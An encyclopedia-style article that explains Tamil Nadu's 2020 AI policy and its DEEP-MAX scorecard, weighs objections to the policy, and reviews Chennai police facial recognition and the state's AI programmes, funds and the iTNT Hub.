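# Tamil Nadu's Safe and Ethical AI Policy and Chennai's AI hub

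## The 2020 policy and the DEEP-MAX scorecard

The Government of Tamil Nadu's *Tamil Nadu Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020* sets guidelines for public bodies in the Indian state that buy or use artificial intelligence (AI). Before putting an AI system into public use, these bodies are to apply the policy's two instruments: TAM-DEF, a list of six challenges that AI poses for a government, and the DEEP-MAX scorecard, which rates the system on seven parameters.

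Tamil Nadu lies at the southern tip of India. It has more than 80 million residents, about as many as Germany, according to Wharton's *How Tamil Nadu Used Technology to Tackle the Coronavirus Crisis*. Its capital, Chennai, is also the main centre of its software industry. The Tamil Nadu e-Governance Agency (TNeGA), in Chennai, builds digital services for the state's departments. It wrote the AI policy and is responsible for helping departments apply it.

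### Origin and scope

The state's minister for information technology promised an AI policy during a budget session of the Legislative Assembly. The head of TNeGA e-mailed the Information Technology Department on 8 September 2020, and ten days later the department approved the policy as Government Order (G.O.) 24. A G.O. is a decision of the state's executive, so the department can revise the policy without a legislative vote. The Chief Minister, Edappadi K. Palaniswami, presented it at the technology conference Connect 2020 together with policies on blockchain and cybersecurity. According to the central government's portal IndiaAI, this made Tamil Nadu the first Indian state with its own policies in all three fields. A Government of India page wrongly attributes the DEEP-MAX scorecard to G.O. 25 of 2024, which set up the state's later AI Mission (Government of Tamil Nadu, 2024).

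The drafters gave two reasons why AI needs its own policy. One is that responsibility for an AI system is hard to trace, a point they took from the legal scholar Matthew Scherer. Programmers in many countries write the components, often anonymously, and others later combine them without coordination. The finished system may also be opaque, because the vendor keeps it secret or because methods such as deep learning do not yield explanations.

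The other reason is that a government uses AI to deliver services and cut waste, but also regulates it to keep it benign. The drafters called these roles "twin but conflicting". A department that wants a faster fraud check has a motive to approve a tool that a regulator would hold back.

The policy applies to bodies that the state owns, controls or aids, directly or indirectly. It also covers cooperatives, trusts, societies, boards and public companies that the state runs or whose officers it appoints, and the state's partnerships and joint ventures. It applies to private firms only as suppliers to these bodies. A private lender that scores loan applicants with AI therefore has no obligations under the policy, although the drafters used an unfair credit-scoring system as an example of harm. A cooperative bank under state control would be covered. The wording about aid would also cover a privately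 run college that takes a state grant.

### Where the two instruments came from

Both TAM-DEF and DEEP-MAX had appeared a year earlier in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Dwivedi, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a long opinion paper that the policy cites. The paper collected contributions from several dozen specialists after a workshop at Swansea University in June 2019. Santosh K. Misra alone signed the contribution that introduces TAM-DEF and DEEP-MAX. The paper gives his post as chief executive and Commissioner of e-Governance in the Government of Tamil Nadu, with a note that the views are his own. Wharton's 2020 interview also identifies Misra as chief executive of TNeGA, and G.O. 24 credits him, by that post, with formulating the policy.

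The citation "Dwivedi et al., 2019" refers to a proposal by Misra, the official whose agency then wrote the scorecard into state policy, so it gives the design no independent support. Misra reported no trial of the scorecard on a real system.

He compared the AI concerns of Intel, Germany, Japan, the British Standards Institution, India's national strategy and others, and found that they varied widely. He argued that officials needed a common list that covered the critical problems but was short enough to be "tractable and implementable".

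### Six challenges, seven parameters

The Government of Tamil Nadu took over Misra's six challenges with little change:

- Transparency and audit. The supplier should be able to explain how the system reaches a decision, and the system should leave an audit trail for disputes and court cases.
- Accountability and legal issues. For an ordinary machine, the law holds the operator, owner or manufacturer liable. Once a machine decides autonomously, it is much harder to settle who answers for the result.
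- Misuse protection. People may turn a system to purposes its makers did not intend.
- Digital divide and data deficit. Communities with little internet access or poor data stand to gain least from AI, and their voices may not register in it.
- Ethics. This has two parts, privacy and data protection on one side and human and environmental values on the other.
- Fairness and equity. A system should show no gender or racial bias and should stay away from "social profiling", above all in law enforcement, fraud detection and crime prevention.

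DEEP-MAX turns these concerns into scores. The policy presents the scorecard as the tool for all six challenges but does not match the scorecard's items to individual challenges. Misra matched them in 2019, and the table follows his scheme, using the policy's wording for the questions.

| TAM-DEF challenge | DEEP-MAX parameter | Question for the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and equity | Diversity | How well did training cover differences of race, gender, religion, language, colour, features, food habits and accent? |
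| Fairness and equity | Equity and fairness | Does the system promote equity and treat everyone fairly? |
| Ethics | Ethics | How well does it preserve dignity, fairness, respect, compassion and kindness? |
| Ethics | Privacy and data protection | How well does it protect individuals' privacy, and does it have protective features built in? |
| Misuse protection | Misuse protection | Does the design inhibit or discourage misuse? |
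| Transparency and audit | Audit and transparency | How well can an auditor check the system's decisions? |
| Digital divide and data deficit | Cross-geography and society (the X) | How well does it work across regions and social groups, especially disadvantaged ones? |
| Accountability and legal issues | None | None |

The scorecard does not score accountability. The nearest parameter, audit and transparency, covers whether an auditor can trace a decision, but not who is responsible if the decision is wrong. For example, a pension office could have a complete log of a mistaken refusal and still argue with its supplier over who must pay.

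The policy gives no reason for the omission, but Misra had explained in 2019 that it was deliberate. Misra's reasons were that liability belongs to the law and "does not lend itself easily towards scorecard mathematics", and that laws differ between countries. *Public Policy Challenges to AI-Driven GovTech Solutions in India*, a later book chapter by Misra and Gupta, repeats both reasons. The argument from differing laws fits the worldwide rating scheme that Misra also proposed, but it is weaker for a single state that buys under one body of law. A department there could ask yes-or-no questions about whether the contract names a liable party and whether citizens have somewhere to appeal. Accountability still has a place in the policy, since departments are also to weigh a system against the six challenges before rollout, but nobody has to record a result for it.

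The policy also omits some smaller parts of Misra's article. Misra's ethics score covered environmental sustainability and a special duty towards children, the elderly, pregnant women and the sick. The policy keeps "environmental values" as a heading under TAM-DEF, but its ethics score covers only conduct towards people. Misra's audit score included whether anyone can explain the system's decisions, while the policy's covers only auditability. A neural network with a complete log of inputs and outputs could therefore meet the policy's audit criterion even if nobody could explain its decisions.

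### How a department is to buy an AI system

The procurement chapter sets out these steps:

1. The department consults the Centre of Excellence in Emerging Technologies, TNeGA's technology unit, before it buys any AI system.
2. With help from TNeGA, it scores the system on each parameter: 1 if the system meets the criterion, 0 if it does not.
3. It may ignore parameters that are inconsequential for the intended use. The policy's example is the diversity score of a tool that identifies pests.
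4. After deployment it rescores the system, at intervals of six months at most, because a system that goes on learning may drift away from the behaviour that earned its scores.
5. The government may reject or recall a system that misses its acceptability criteria, which it can set and revise for different uses.

The steps are less binding than the sequence suggests. Agencies "would have to follow" the guidelines as a whole, but the policy uses "request" for consulting TNeGA and "encourage" for updating scores, and it only suggests the six-month interval. An earlier chapter is firmer about periodic updates but gives no interval. Misra had written in 2019 that governments would need to mandate them. The policy sets no penalty for departments that skip a step.

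The policy also sets no pass mark for DEEP-MAX. A system needs a "satisfactory" score, and the government has the right to decide what is satisfactory. The policy gives no formula for combining the seven scores either, so any total is the reader's own calculation.

TNeGA undertook to work towards a scale from 0 to 10 on each parameter. This requires standard test data sets, each measuring one parameter, and TNeGA planned to seek partners among research institutes, standards bodies, other governments and non-profits to design and maintain them. In his contribution to Dwivedi and colleagues' paper, Misra called this "a significant work" because some AI systems take images, some voices and others numbers. He named seven classes of application, from computer vision to financial decision-making, so one data set for each of the seven parameters in each class would make 49.

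A data set may be the wrong way to test some parameters. With enough labelled photographs, a tester can compare a system's error rates across regions or skin colours. But photographs cannot show whether a design discourages misuse, which depends on who has access, what the software blocks and what the buyer's staff may do with the results. Misra ranked misuse as the toughest of his six challenges.

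### An invented example: two fraud detectors

Suppose a welfare department wants software that flags fraudulent pension claims, and two vendors each offer a detector. The products and figures in this example are invented.

Detector A works equally well in every district. It logs each search but blocks none, so any officer with a password can run it on a neighbour or a political opponent. It scores 0 on misuse protection and 1 on everything else.

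Detector B allows searches only in cases that a supervisor has opened. Its maker trained it mostly on city records. Out of 1,000 honest pensioners in Chennai it wrongly flags 20. Out of 1,000 in remote hill districts, where relatives may share one telephone and one bank account, it wrongly flags 120. It scores 0 on performance across regions and 1 on everything else. (A strict scorer might mark B down on equity as well, since Misra conceded that the challenges overlap. The example counts the fault once.)

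Detectors A and B each score 6 out of 7. The harm from A depends on who holds the password and may never occur. The harm from B begins on the first day and affects honest people in the hills six times as often, and they may find it hard to contest a stopped pension. A needs access controls, which a vendor could add in a software update, while B needs new training data or a restriction to cities.

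The rule on inconsequential parameters can remove both faults from the scores. If the department drops the misuse protection parameter on the grounds that only its own staff will use the tool, A scores 6 out of 6. If it starts with a pilot in Chennai and drops the parameter for performance across regions, B scores 6 out of 6, and keeps that score after the department extends the pilot to the hills, until somebody rescores it.

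A pass mark on the total would not distinguish the two, since both would pass at 6 and fail at 7. The finer scale would not solve this by itself. Out of a maximum of 70, a system with six tens and a zero scores 60, as does one with four nines and three eights. A minimum score on each parameter would work better, and the state can already require one under its power to set criteria for each use. For instance, it could require misuse protection in any tool that singles out named people.

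### Objections to the design

The argument for starting with binary scores, one or zero, is practical. Calculating a score such as 7.4 for equity requires test data, but an official with the system's documentation can answer seven yes-or-no questions before signing a contract. Writing after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, Misra and Gupta recommended starting with binary scores and adding finer ones as standard test data became available. They said those data sets still had to be developed. Tamil Nadu also had no other Indian state's policy to copy in 2020.

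This is a good case for asking the questions, but it leaves open how officials should answer them. The Free Software Foundation Tamil Nadu, which argues for software with openly available source code, soon raised this problem. Its office bearers met three days after the order. In *Comments on AI Policy 2020* (2020), they welcomed the policy and asked what threshold shows that an algorithm takes proper account of social discrimination, how anyone would know the test data are correct, and whether humans or other algorithms would do the evaluating.

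The policy settles part of this by having the buying body check the system with TNeGA's help. Both have an interest in the result, because the department wants the tool and TNeGA develops AI tools itself, including a cataract screening app that Misra and Gupta describe. The policy also provides for open competitions in which outsiders solve government problems with AI. TNeGA would help market the winning solutions, and the intellectual property would be jointly owned. The agency could then end up assessing software in which the state has a commercial stake. The drafters named the conflict between using AI and regulating it, but they placed both roles in one agency, overseen by a monitoring committee under the state's chief secretary.

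The policy does not specify who decides that a parameter is inconsequential, and it does not require a written reason. Even in the pest example, the diversity parameter matters if farmers can speak to the tool, because it covers accent and language.

Lack of expertise is another weakness. Abhivardhan and Singh (2025), in *Government with Algorithms*, fault India's central government for turning to blockchains and automated compliance tools when agencies, regulators and courts lack the technical knowledge these tools require. Their criticism is of the central government's approach, not DEEP-MAX, but the scorecard also depends on officials' competence. The drafters planned AI training for officials, legislators and judges, but by their own description TNeGA's technology centre had started work "with few resources in place".

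FSFTN demanded that the state release the source code of AI systems in public services under a free-software licence, so that outside programmers could help check them for faults. To check a system that learns from examples, programmers would also need its training data, because bias often enters there. The policy does not promise to release that data, but it offers the public a certificate about it on the planned ACTS blockchain, a public ledger that is also meant to hold the scores.

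FSFTN's strongest objection was about the state's own use of AI. It noted that India had no proper data protection law at the time, a gap Parliament addressed with the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. It also said the policy had no provision on mass surveillance and did not address whether the police would use AI to hunt down dissenters and protesters.

The policy tells designers to avoid social profiling in law enforcement. It also discusses the case of somebody altering a face-recognition system, built to catch dangerous criminals, for unscrupulous ends, and proposes a tamper-proof record of every change to the image database. But it treats misuse as use for "other than intended purposes". A police force that set out to identify the people in a protest march, and logged every change to its database, would be using the system as intended. The policy leaves out Misra's 2019 warning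 that dictatorial governments could use AI to suppress freedom.

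## How the policy has been applied, and police facial recognition

The scorecard can restrain the police, or any other public body, only if officials have to use it. The Government of Tamil Nadu addressed G.O. 24 to every secretariat department, all heads of department and all district collectors, and did not exempt the police. An official who ignores it disobeys a government instruction. Residents have less to rely on, because the policy gives them no right to see a score and no complaint procedure.

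The policy's wording also softens as it goes on. Under the scorecard chapter, scores for all AI systems in public use "have to be stored" on the ACTS blockchain, but the later procurement chapter only encourages departments to use it. Under the oversight chapter, the bodies listed in section 4 are expected to "strictly adhere" to the guidelines in section 7. In the published booklet, however, the list of bodies is in section 5 and the procurement steps are in section 8. Read literally, the sentence covers the scorecard but not the procurement steps. More probably, somebody added a chapter late and nobody corrected the references.

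### The ledger and the committee

TNeGA was to build ACTS (AI Certification, Transparency and Scorecard) as a blockchain, in which each new batch of entries contains a short code computed from the batch before it. If somebody alters an old entry, that batch's code changes and the later batches no longer match. If a department recorded a 0 for privacy in March and replaced it with a 1 in June without a new assessment, anyone with an earlier copy of the ledger could spot the change.

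The ledger could not show that the March score was right. If an official gives a system a score of 1 for equity without testing it, that entry is as permanent as a careful one. Similarly, the drafters expected the training-data certificate to let people easily check whether developers had used diverse data, but a reader of the ledger could confirm only that somebody had certified this. The protection against tampering also depends on outsiders keeping copies, because an agency that held every copy could change an entry and recompute the whole chain.

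The other means of enforcement is the monitoring committee under the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant. Its members are senior officers from selected departments, including the law department, and experts from universities or research institutes. A chief secretary can put pressure on a reluctant department in ways TNeGA cannot. But the policy gives the committee no meeting schedule, no duty to publish and no stated power over a department that ignores it. The covering order also assigns monitoring to TNeGA, in consultation with the Information Technology Department, so it is unclear who is accountable for a lapse.

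### The record since 2020

By early December 2026, no DEEP-MAX score for a named system had come to light, nor had any tender requiring one. Departments may still have scored systems and kept the results in procurement files. Until ACTS exists, the policy also allows TNeGA to store scores by another method, which need not be public.

The state's later documents are more informative because they cover matters where the scorecard should have come up. The Tamil Nadu government's *Formulation of Tamil Nadu Artificial Intelligence Mission Document* (2024), issued as G.O. 25, approved TNAIM, the state's AI programme. The annex's chapters on objectives, first uses, staffing and tenders mention neither TAM-DEF nor DEEP-MAX. They assign an in-house team to review applications that companies or other departments build, which is where a scorecard would fit. For outside developers, the key factors in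 the technical evaluation are a history of successful AI projects and project volume. The annex also lists guidelines for government use of AI as work still to be done, although the state had approved such guidelines four years earlier.

The Tamil Nadu government's *Policy Note 2025-2026* follows the same pattern. Departments submit policy notes to the Legislative Assembly with their budget requests to describe their work and plans. The introduction credits TNeGA with implementing the state's AI policy. But the AI chapter describes TNAIM and lists ethics guidelines as an objective, without mentioning the scorecard or the monitoring committee.

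In 2020, the plan was for TNeGA to offer ACTS once it had rolled out a statewide blockchain platform, Nambikkai Inaiyam. The first phase of that platform was running by 2025, so the lack of a platform no longer explains why the ACTS ledger is missing. The platform secured more than 350,000 certificates, including birth, income and school certificates, and more than 3.6 million documents from the registration department, which handles land transactions. The blockchain chapter lists functions that TNeGA plans to add, such as asset management and track and trace, but not ACTS.

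### The commitments of August 2026

In August 2026, three months after a new state government created an AI ministry, the minister, Kumar R., presented the policy note for 2026-27 to the Assembly. The DEEP-MAX scorecard reappeared in the note. According to Deccan Chronicle's *TN Pushes AI, Digital Governance And High-Speed Connectivity*, departments are to assess AI systems with TAM-DEF and deploy them under the scorecard. People affected by AI-assisted government decisions will have the right to know that the state used AI, receive a written explanation in Tamil or English, and have a designated human officer review the decision.

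For a pensioner whose payment has stopped, these rights are more useful than a score, which describes how a system behaves in general and not what went wrong in one case. If a department owes people written explanations, it also has a reason to avoid buying software that cannot supply them, because its officers would have to make up the reasons afterwards.

But a policy note only states a government's intentions, and no order putting these rights into effect had come to light by early December 2026. Such an order would have to settle how quickly a department must reply, whether a pension continues during the review and whether the officer can overrule the software. It would also have to define an AI-assisted decision. Refusing a pension is clearly a decision, but a policeman's choice to hold someone at the roadside after a face search may not count as one.

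### How the police came to use face recognition

The Chennai police were using face recognition three years before the policy. The Federal, a news site, reports that they first used an app called FaceTagr in October 2017 in T Nagar, a shopping district. The app's database started with photographs of 12,000 criminals. By April 2018 it had photographs and other records of 67,000 people from Tamil Nadu and neighbouring Puducherry.

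One other project ended before it could test the policy. In 2018, the state sanctioned Rs 85.25 lakh (about 8.5 million rupees) for facial recognition at the Secretariat, its administrative headquarters. The Tamil Nadu government cancelled the project in *Installation of Facial Recognition System for Secretariat* (2021), five months after the AI policy, though the timing alone does not show that the two are connected.

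A statewide police facial recognition system followed in October 2021, a year after the policy. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a central government research body, built it on the national crime database, the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS). The Hindu reported that the system had more than 530,000 photographs at launch, and Madras Musings later reported about 660,000.

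An officer on patrol uses a phone to photograph a person, and the software compares the face with every photograph in the database. Citizen Matters' *Can the Chennai police use facial recognition technology on you?* contrasts this with unlocking a phone, which compares a face only with the phone owner's. TNeGA also uses face recognition to check identities, as when schools used its app to verify students in early 2024.

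The number of comparisons matters because each one can go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that software produces a false match once in every 100,000 comparisons. Someone unlocking a phone with their face runs that risk once. Searching 660,000 photographs for a person who is not among them would produce 6.6 false matches on average. With FaceTagr's original 12,000 photographs, the figure would be 0.12. As a database grows, an innocent person is more likely to resemble somebody in it, even if the software stays the same.

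Police can reduce false matches by ignoring results below a similarity threshold, but this also discards some true matches. The Delhi Police disclosed in 2022 that they treat matches above 80% similarity as positive, according to The Hindu's *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology*. They gave no reason for choosing 80%. The figure is the software's measure of how alike two images are, so it does not mean that four out of five such matches are correct.

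No threshold for the Tamil Nadu system is publicly known. According to senior officers in DT Next's *Facial recognition software launched to find repeat offenders*, the app instead shows the 20 people who most closely resemble the person stopped. If the list is always full and nobody appears on it twice, at least 19 of the 20 are other people, and all 20 are if the person stopped is not in the database. The officer at the roadside then has to choose one of them or dismiss them all.

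### The police case and the objections

The Hindu lists the official purposes as tracing suspects and missing people, identifying bodies, and checking whether a person has a pending warrant or is under investigation at another station. Facial recognition is easiest to justify for identifying bodies, because a false match there doesn't put anyone in jail. It sends an officer to the wrong family, which is painful, but relatives or other evidence can correct the mistake.

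Vinit Dev Wankhede, head of the State Crime Records Bureau, defended the system as "a prevention and detection tool rather than a prosecution tool", Madras Musings reports. On this view, a match is only a lead, and prosecutors still have to prove the case by other means. This reasonably addresses worries about wrongful convictions, but it is less reassuring for people whom police stop, search or detain because of a match.

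Such stops drew public attention in December 2022, when a Chennai man wrote on Twitter that police had stopped him and photographed his face. The city police replied that they used the system to check people at night and that there was "nothing to worry about", according to The News Minute's *TN MP expresses concern over face recognition of citizens by cops*. D. Ravikumar, a member of the national parliament, then wrote to the chief minister about a reported plan to add security camera images to the database. He also argued that people cannot freely consent to a photograph when a police officer demands it.

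Wankhede relied on what he called the Criminal Identification Act, presumably the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022. That law's main power to take photographs and other measurements applies to convicts and people under arrest or preventive detention. A magistrate can extend it to others for an investigation, but an ordinary pedestrian out at night falls into neither group.

The Carnegie Endowment (2020), an American think tank, had already argued that no Indian law authorised police facial recognition. The central home ministry had based the legality of its planned national system on a 2009 Cabinet note, which is a procedural document and not a law. Carnegie also cited a 2019 Bombay High Court ruling under which the state must show that an intrusion on privacy is proportionate and cannot merely cite law and order. In Delhi, a court had first directed the police to use the technology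 in January 2018, specifically to find missing children. Tamil Nadu's police also cite missing people, but searching for a missing child does not require a database of half a million suspects and offenders.

Other objections concern the database. Babu (2026), in *India is Building Surveillance Infrastructure on Broken Data and Bad Policing*, draws on doctoral research among Tamil Nadu's police officers and data entry operators. Operators were instructed to collect photographs of "bad characters" and "suspects" who were not yet involved in any case. Software often made mistakes converting Tamil names into English letters, and hurried operators left fields empty.

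Babu also argues that decades of discriminatory policing have left Dalits (members of castes once treated as untouchable), tribal communities and Muslims over-represented in the data. Even software that never confused two faces would not fix this, because an officer who stopped two equally law-abiding people would still be more likely to find a record for the one whose neighbourhood the police had watched more closely.

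The app does not necessarily protect people with no record either. Some officers admitted to Babu that they had detained people on "instinct" after a clear negative result. The gravest case in the article is that of Vignesh, a 25-year-old Dalit man. A face search at a traffic stop brought up a minor pending case, which led to a chase and, according to Babu, to his torture and death in custody. The software may have identified him correctly. The article does not report the number of interviews or how common these practices were, so it is evidence only that they happened.

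In 2024 attackers broke into the police facial recognition portal and took 800,000 lines of data, including information on more than 50,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Indian police adopt facial recognition despite risk of massive data breaches*. The stolen data included officers' names and phone numbers, as well as details from first information reports, the records police make when they register an offence. It went on sale on the dark web. The head of the firm that exposed the breach warned that fraudsters could pose as police and demand money from the families of accused people. The police deactivated a compromised administrator account.

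Police can also get much more data from a face match than they could in 2021. The crime database feeds the National Intelligence Grid (NATGRID), which combines police records with bank, telephone and travel data. Babu writes that some Tamil Nadu officers have had access to these combined records since 2025, and that NATGRID was reportedly receiving 45,000 requests a month by December of that year. The Tamil Nadu government's plan for TNAIM includes AI analysis of crime records and predictive policing, which uses past crime data to decide where to send officers. If those data over-represent some communities, patrols will keep going to the same streets and record more offences there, which will make the forecasts appear correct.

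### Scoring the police system

The table applies the seven parameters to the 2021 system, using public evidence only.

| Parameter | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Unknown | C-DAC's training data are not publicly documented. |
| Equity and fairness | Failed | Operators collected photographs of people with no case against them, and Babu found that this falls hardest on minorities. |
| Ethics | Unknown | The policy has no test for dignity or compassion, and most complaints concern officers' conduct. |
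| Privacy and data protection | Failed | Attackers obtained data on more than 50,000 people in 2024. |
| Misuse protection | Unknown | There is no public account of whether the app logs searches or blocks improper ones. |
| Audit and transparency | Unknown | It is unclear whether an auditor could reconstruct a search and the officer's choice from the results. |
| Performance across regions and groups | Unknown | No error rates by district, sex or community are public. |

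The score for misuse protection is debatable. Biometric Update notes criticism that the police have no formal criteria for treating someone as a suspect, and a stricter scorer would fail the system for this. But checking people at night does not count as misuse under the policy's narrow definition, because the Chennai police openly described it as a purpose of the system. The proposed record of changes to the image database would not have helped either, because it would show that operators had instructions to add the photographs they added of people with no case against them.

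The policy's binary scale has no mark for "unknown", so the system scores 0 out of 7 if the scorer gives 0 for everything unproven, and 5 out of 7 if the scorer accepts the supplier's word on the five unknowns. The policy sets no pass mark, so the government could approve the system with either score. The scorecard leaves out legal issues, so the objection that no law authorises these searches does not affect the total.

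### Data protection and access to records

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does little to fill this gap. Section 17 exempts processing for the prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of offences from most of the Act. The police would still have to take reasonable security measures, but the Act would not require them to tell people about a breach like the one in 2024. A person whose photograph is in the database could not use the Act to see the entry or have it corrected or erased. The central government can also exempt state bodies from the whole Act on grounds such as security and public order. The Act's main duties do not take effect until May 2027, under the timetable the government published in November 2025.

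This leaves the Right to Information (RTI) Act, which lets citizens request government records. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, used it to obtain the Delhi Police's 80% threshold, after several refusals and an appeal to the Central Information Commission. In Tamil Nadu, Project Panoptic's *RTI to Tamil Nadu e-Governance Agency and School Education Department* asked which rules govern face recognition at a government school in Chennai. A similar request to the police could resolve several of the unknowns in the table.

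Such requests may become harder. In 2026 the new state government issued an order seeking to exempt its Public (Law and Order) Department from the RTI Act, as The News Minute's *Tamil Nadu exempts Law and Order department from RTI, curbing public scrutiny* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover the police force's own records.

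## State AI programmes, the iTNT Hub and university research

Chennai could be an AI hub by having public programmes and start-ups, producing research, housing the computers that AI runs on, or supplying skilled workers. Having one of these does not guarantee the others. A data centre may serve customers abroad and employ few people in the city, and a university laboratory may release models that companies elsewhere turn into products. The state's programmes and the work of IIT Madras, the Indian Institute of Technology in Chennai, relate to the first two.

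### TNAIM's first two years

The Tamil Nadu Artificial Intelligence Mission (TNAIM) aims to make the state one of the leading AI hubs within five years. The state approved it on 9 October 2024 with Rs 13.93 crore (about 139 million rupees) for two years, under the Information Technology and Digital Services Department's *G.O.(Ms).No.25* (2024). Of this, Rs 8 crore is for software development, Rs 3.2 crore for infrastructure at the iTNT Hub, Rs 1.93 crore for staff, and Rs 0.8 crore for a conference, workshops, a hackathon and training.

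TNeGA's governing council approves each software project, the state electronics company ELCOT pays for it, and the government reimburses ELCOT only after the project is complete. The Rs 8 crore for software is therefore an upper limit.

The mission has eight focus areas, including training, support for start-ups and the adoption of AI by departments. The first is predictive policy-making, which means using past data to forecast what people will need and what a policy will do. The annex to the order lists 14 uses, such as warning of disease outbreaks, detecting fraud in welfare schemes, simulating the effects of a proposed policy and gauging public opinion.

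Such forecasts have a weakness that appears in the state's TAM-DEF list as "data deficit". Suppose the health department trains a model on past clinic visits and uses it to decide where to send doctors. Because the records cover only people who reached a clinic, a hill village with no bus service would appear healthy, and the department would send doctors elsewhere. The annex calls for explanations of AI-driven predictions, but these would help an official notice the mistake only if they covered who is missing from the data.

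It is hard to establish what TNAIM has delivered. Its two years ended in October 2026. The order required TNeGA to send the government periodic progress reports, but by early December none had been found, nor had any account of how much of the budget the agency spent. The closest public example of predictive policy-making is *TiNAI (Tamil Nadu Land Use Information System)* (2026), a platform listed in the AI policy database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It combines data from several sectors in a digital twin, a computer model of a real place, so that planners can examine climate and urban problems before deciding how to use land. There is no evidence that TNAIM paid for it.

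### A ministry and two companies

TVK, the party of Chief Minister C. Joseph Vijay, promised an AI ministry in its 2026 election manifesto. The new government created one on 21 May by adding AI to the existing portfolio for information technology and digital services, as The Week's *After Kerala, Tamil Nadu also gets minister of AI* explains. DT Next's *TN Cabinet expansion* describes it as a dedicated ministry, but it is more accurately an enlarged one. The minister, Kumar R., is a civil engineer who founded a precast concrete business.

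The manifesto also promised AI innovation hubs in Madurai, Coimbatore, Salem and Tiruchirappalli to support 1,000 start-ups. The previous government had already planned regional branches of the iTNT Hub in all four cities, so the promise partly continues that plan.

In August 2026 the ministry proposed splitting the state's AI work between two companies. TNAIM, which now functions through TNeGA and the foundation behind the iTNT Hub, would become a not-for-profit company. Tamil Nadu AI Vision (TNAIV) would be a new government company that earns money. DT Next sets out the division:

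| | TNAIM | TNAIV |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Not-for-profit company | Taxable government company |
| Main work | AI governance, Tamil language model and data sets, Centres of Excellence, training, research partnerships | Selling computing services, taking up AI projects through leases and concessions |
| Stakes in companies | None mentioned | May hold shares in project companies |
| Land | None mentioned | Long leases from state agencies, which keep ownership |

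The plan uses a separate company because a department can't easily buy shares or charge market prices for computing. The state would award concessions by open competition, which offers some protection against favouritism. TNAIM's responsibilities include high-performance computing infrastructure, while TNAIV is to rent out computing for a fee, and it is unclear from the proposal as reported which of them would own the machines.

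The split could reduce the conflict of interest in the 2020 policy, under which TNeGA both builds AI and helps to assess it. TNAIM would handle AI governance and TNAIV would hold the commercial stakes. But the separation would be incomplete, because TNAIM would also develop the state's language model and both companies would answer to the same ministry. The 2020 policy would apply to both, since it covers state-owned companies. TNAIV would have to score an AI system it bought for public use, but a private customer renting its computers would not have to score its own systems.

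Deccan Chronicle reports that TNAIM's remit will expand to include quantum technology, animation, games and other emerging fields, and that ELCOT will establish a Tamil Nadu AI Centre of Excellence.

### From idea to market at the iTNT Hub

The Tamil Nadu Technology Hub (iTNT Hub) opened in Chennai in May 2023 with money from the central government, the state and industry. It supports "deep tech" start-ups, meaning companies built on new research rather than a new use of familiar technology. These companies often need years of testing before they have anything to sell, which may be longer than ordinary investors will wait.

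The Tamil Nadu government described the hub's programmes in its 2025-26 policy note. Take an invented example of two university researchers who have software that recognises crop diseases from photographs of leaves. They would go through these stages:

1. BEACON, a four-week bootcamp, tests the idea. Through workshops and mentoring, the researchers would find out whether farmers, seed companies or insurers have a use for the software.
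2. PATHFINDER, an incubation programme of 6 to 18 months, takes a group of start-ups from the same sector through product development and fundraising. The hub also has a workshop for building prototypes, which would help if the researchers wanted to put their software into a handheld scanner.
3. iAccelerate, a 16-week programme, prepares a company with a working product to find more customers, meet investors and expand to other regions.

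Taken back to back, the stages last between about 11 months and just under two years. The hub can also invest up to Rs 40 lakh (4 million rupees) in a start-up it supports, through a fund it launched in January 2025. Another objective is to help start-ups sell to the government. A company that does so should meet the DEEP-MAX scorecard, but the programme descriptions include no preparation for it.

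According to the government, by 2025 the hub was supporting more than 80 start-ups, had mentored over 2,600 entrepreneurs and had helped launch 18 products. It had also signed agreements with 137 institutions. At the state's technology summit in January 2025, it arranged 83 meetings between start-ups and investors.

These figures show that the hub is active, but they are weak evidence of its effect. They do not include how many companies are still trading, how much outside investment they raised or how many work on AI. Some would have succeeded without help. A fairer test would compare start-ups that the hub admitted with those it narrowly rejected, using the share of each group that had paying customers after three years.

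### Money announced and money paid

Both the previous government and the new one have chosen the hub to run larger schemes. In January 2026 the then chief minister, M. K. Stalin, launched a Deep Tech Startup Policy that aims to back 100 start-ups and raise Rs 100 crore over five years, according to a news report carried by TaxTMI. The Rs 100 crore target combines public and private money, so the state's share is unclear from that figure.

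On 25 August 2026 the new government announced the Vetri Tamil Nadu Deep-Tech Innovation Fund. Angel One's *Tamil Nadu Government Bets Big on Deep-Tech and AI* (2026) gives its initial size as Rs 50 crore, with a quarter set aside for founders from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official categories for communities that have faced the worst exclusion. The fund is also open to researchers and doctoral students. If it adopted the hub's present investment ceiling of Rs 40 lakh, it could make 125 investments of that size. Divided among the manifesto's 1,000 start-ups, it would provide Rs 5 lakh each, which might not cover an engineer's annual salary.

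In its August budget, the government proposed Arivagam, an AI city with a university, a training centre and a semiconductor testing laboratory. It is the most ambitious of the state's AI plans but has the least funding, with IANS's *TVK Budget 2026-27* (2026) reporting an allocation of Rs 5 crore for a feasibility study. Investing in Tamil Nadu's *Why Tamil Nadu* also lists a Semiconductor Mission 2030 among the state's industrial policies.

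| Programme | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TNAIM | Rs 13.93 crore over two years | Sanctioned in 2024, spending unknown |
| iTNT Hub's investment fund | Up to Rs 40 lakh per start-up | Launched in 2025, total invested unknown |
| Deep Tech Startup Policy | Rs 100 crore over five years | Target for public and private money |
| Vetri innovation fund | Rs 50 crore to start | Announced |
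| Arivagam | Rs 5 crore | Allotted for a feasibility study |
| Startup Data Server Services Scheme | Rs 1.8 crore | 75 start-ups have received it |

Only the last row records money reaching companies. That scheme helps start-ups pay for data-centre services and has given them an average of Rs 2.4 lakh each, according to Deccan Chronicle's figures.

### AI4Bharat and speech recognition in Tamil

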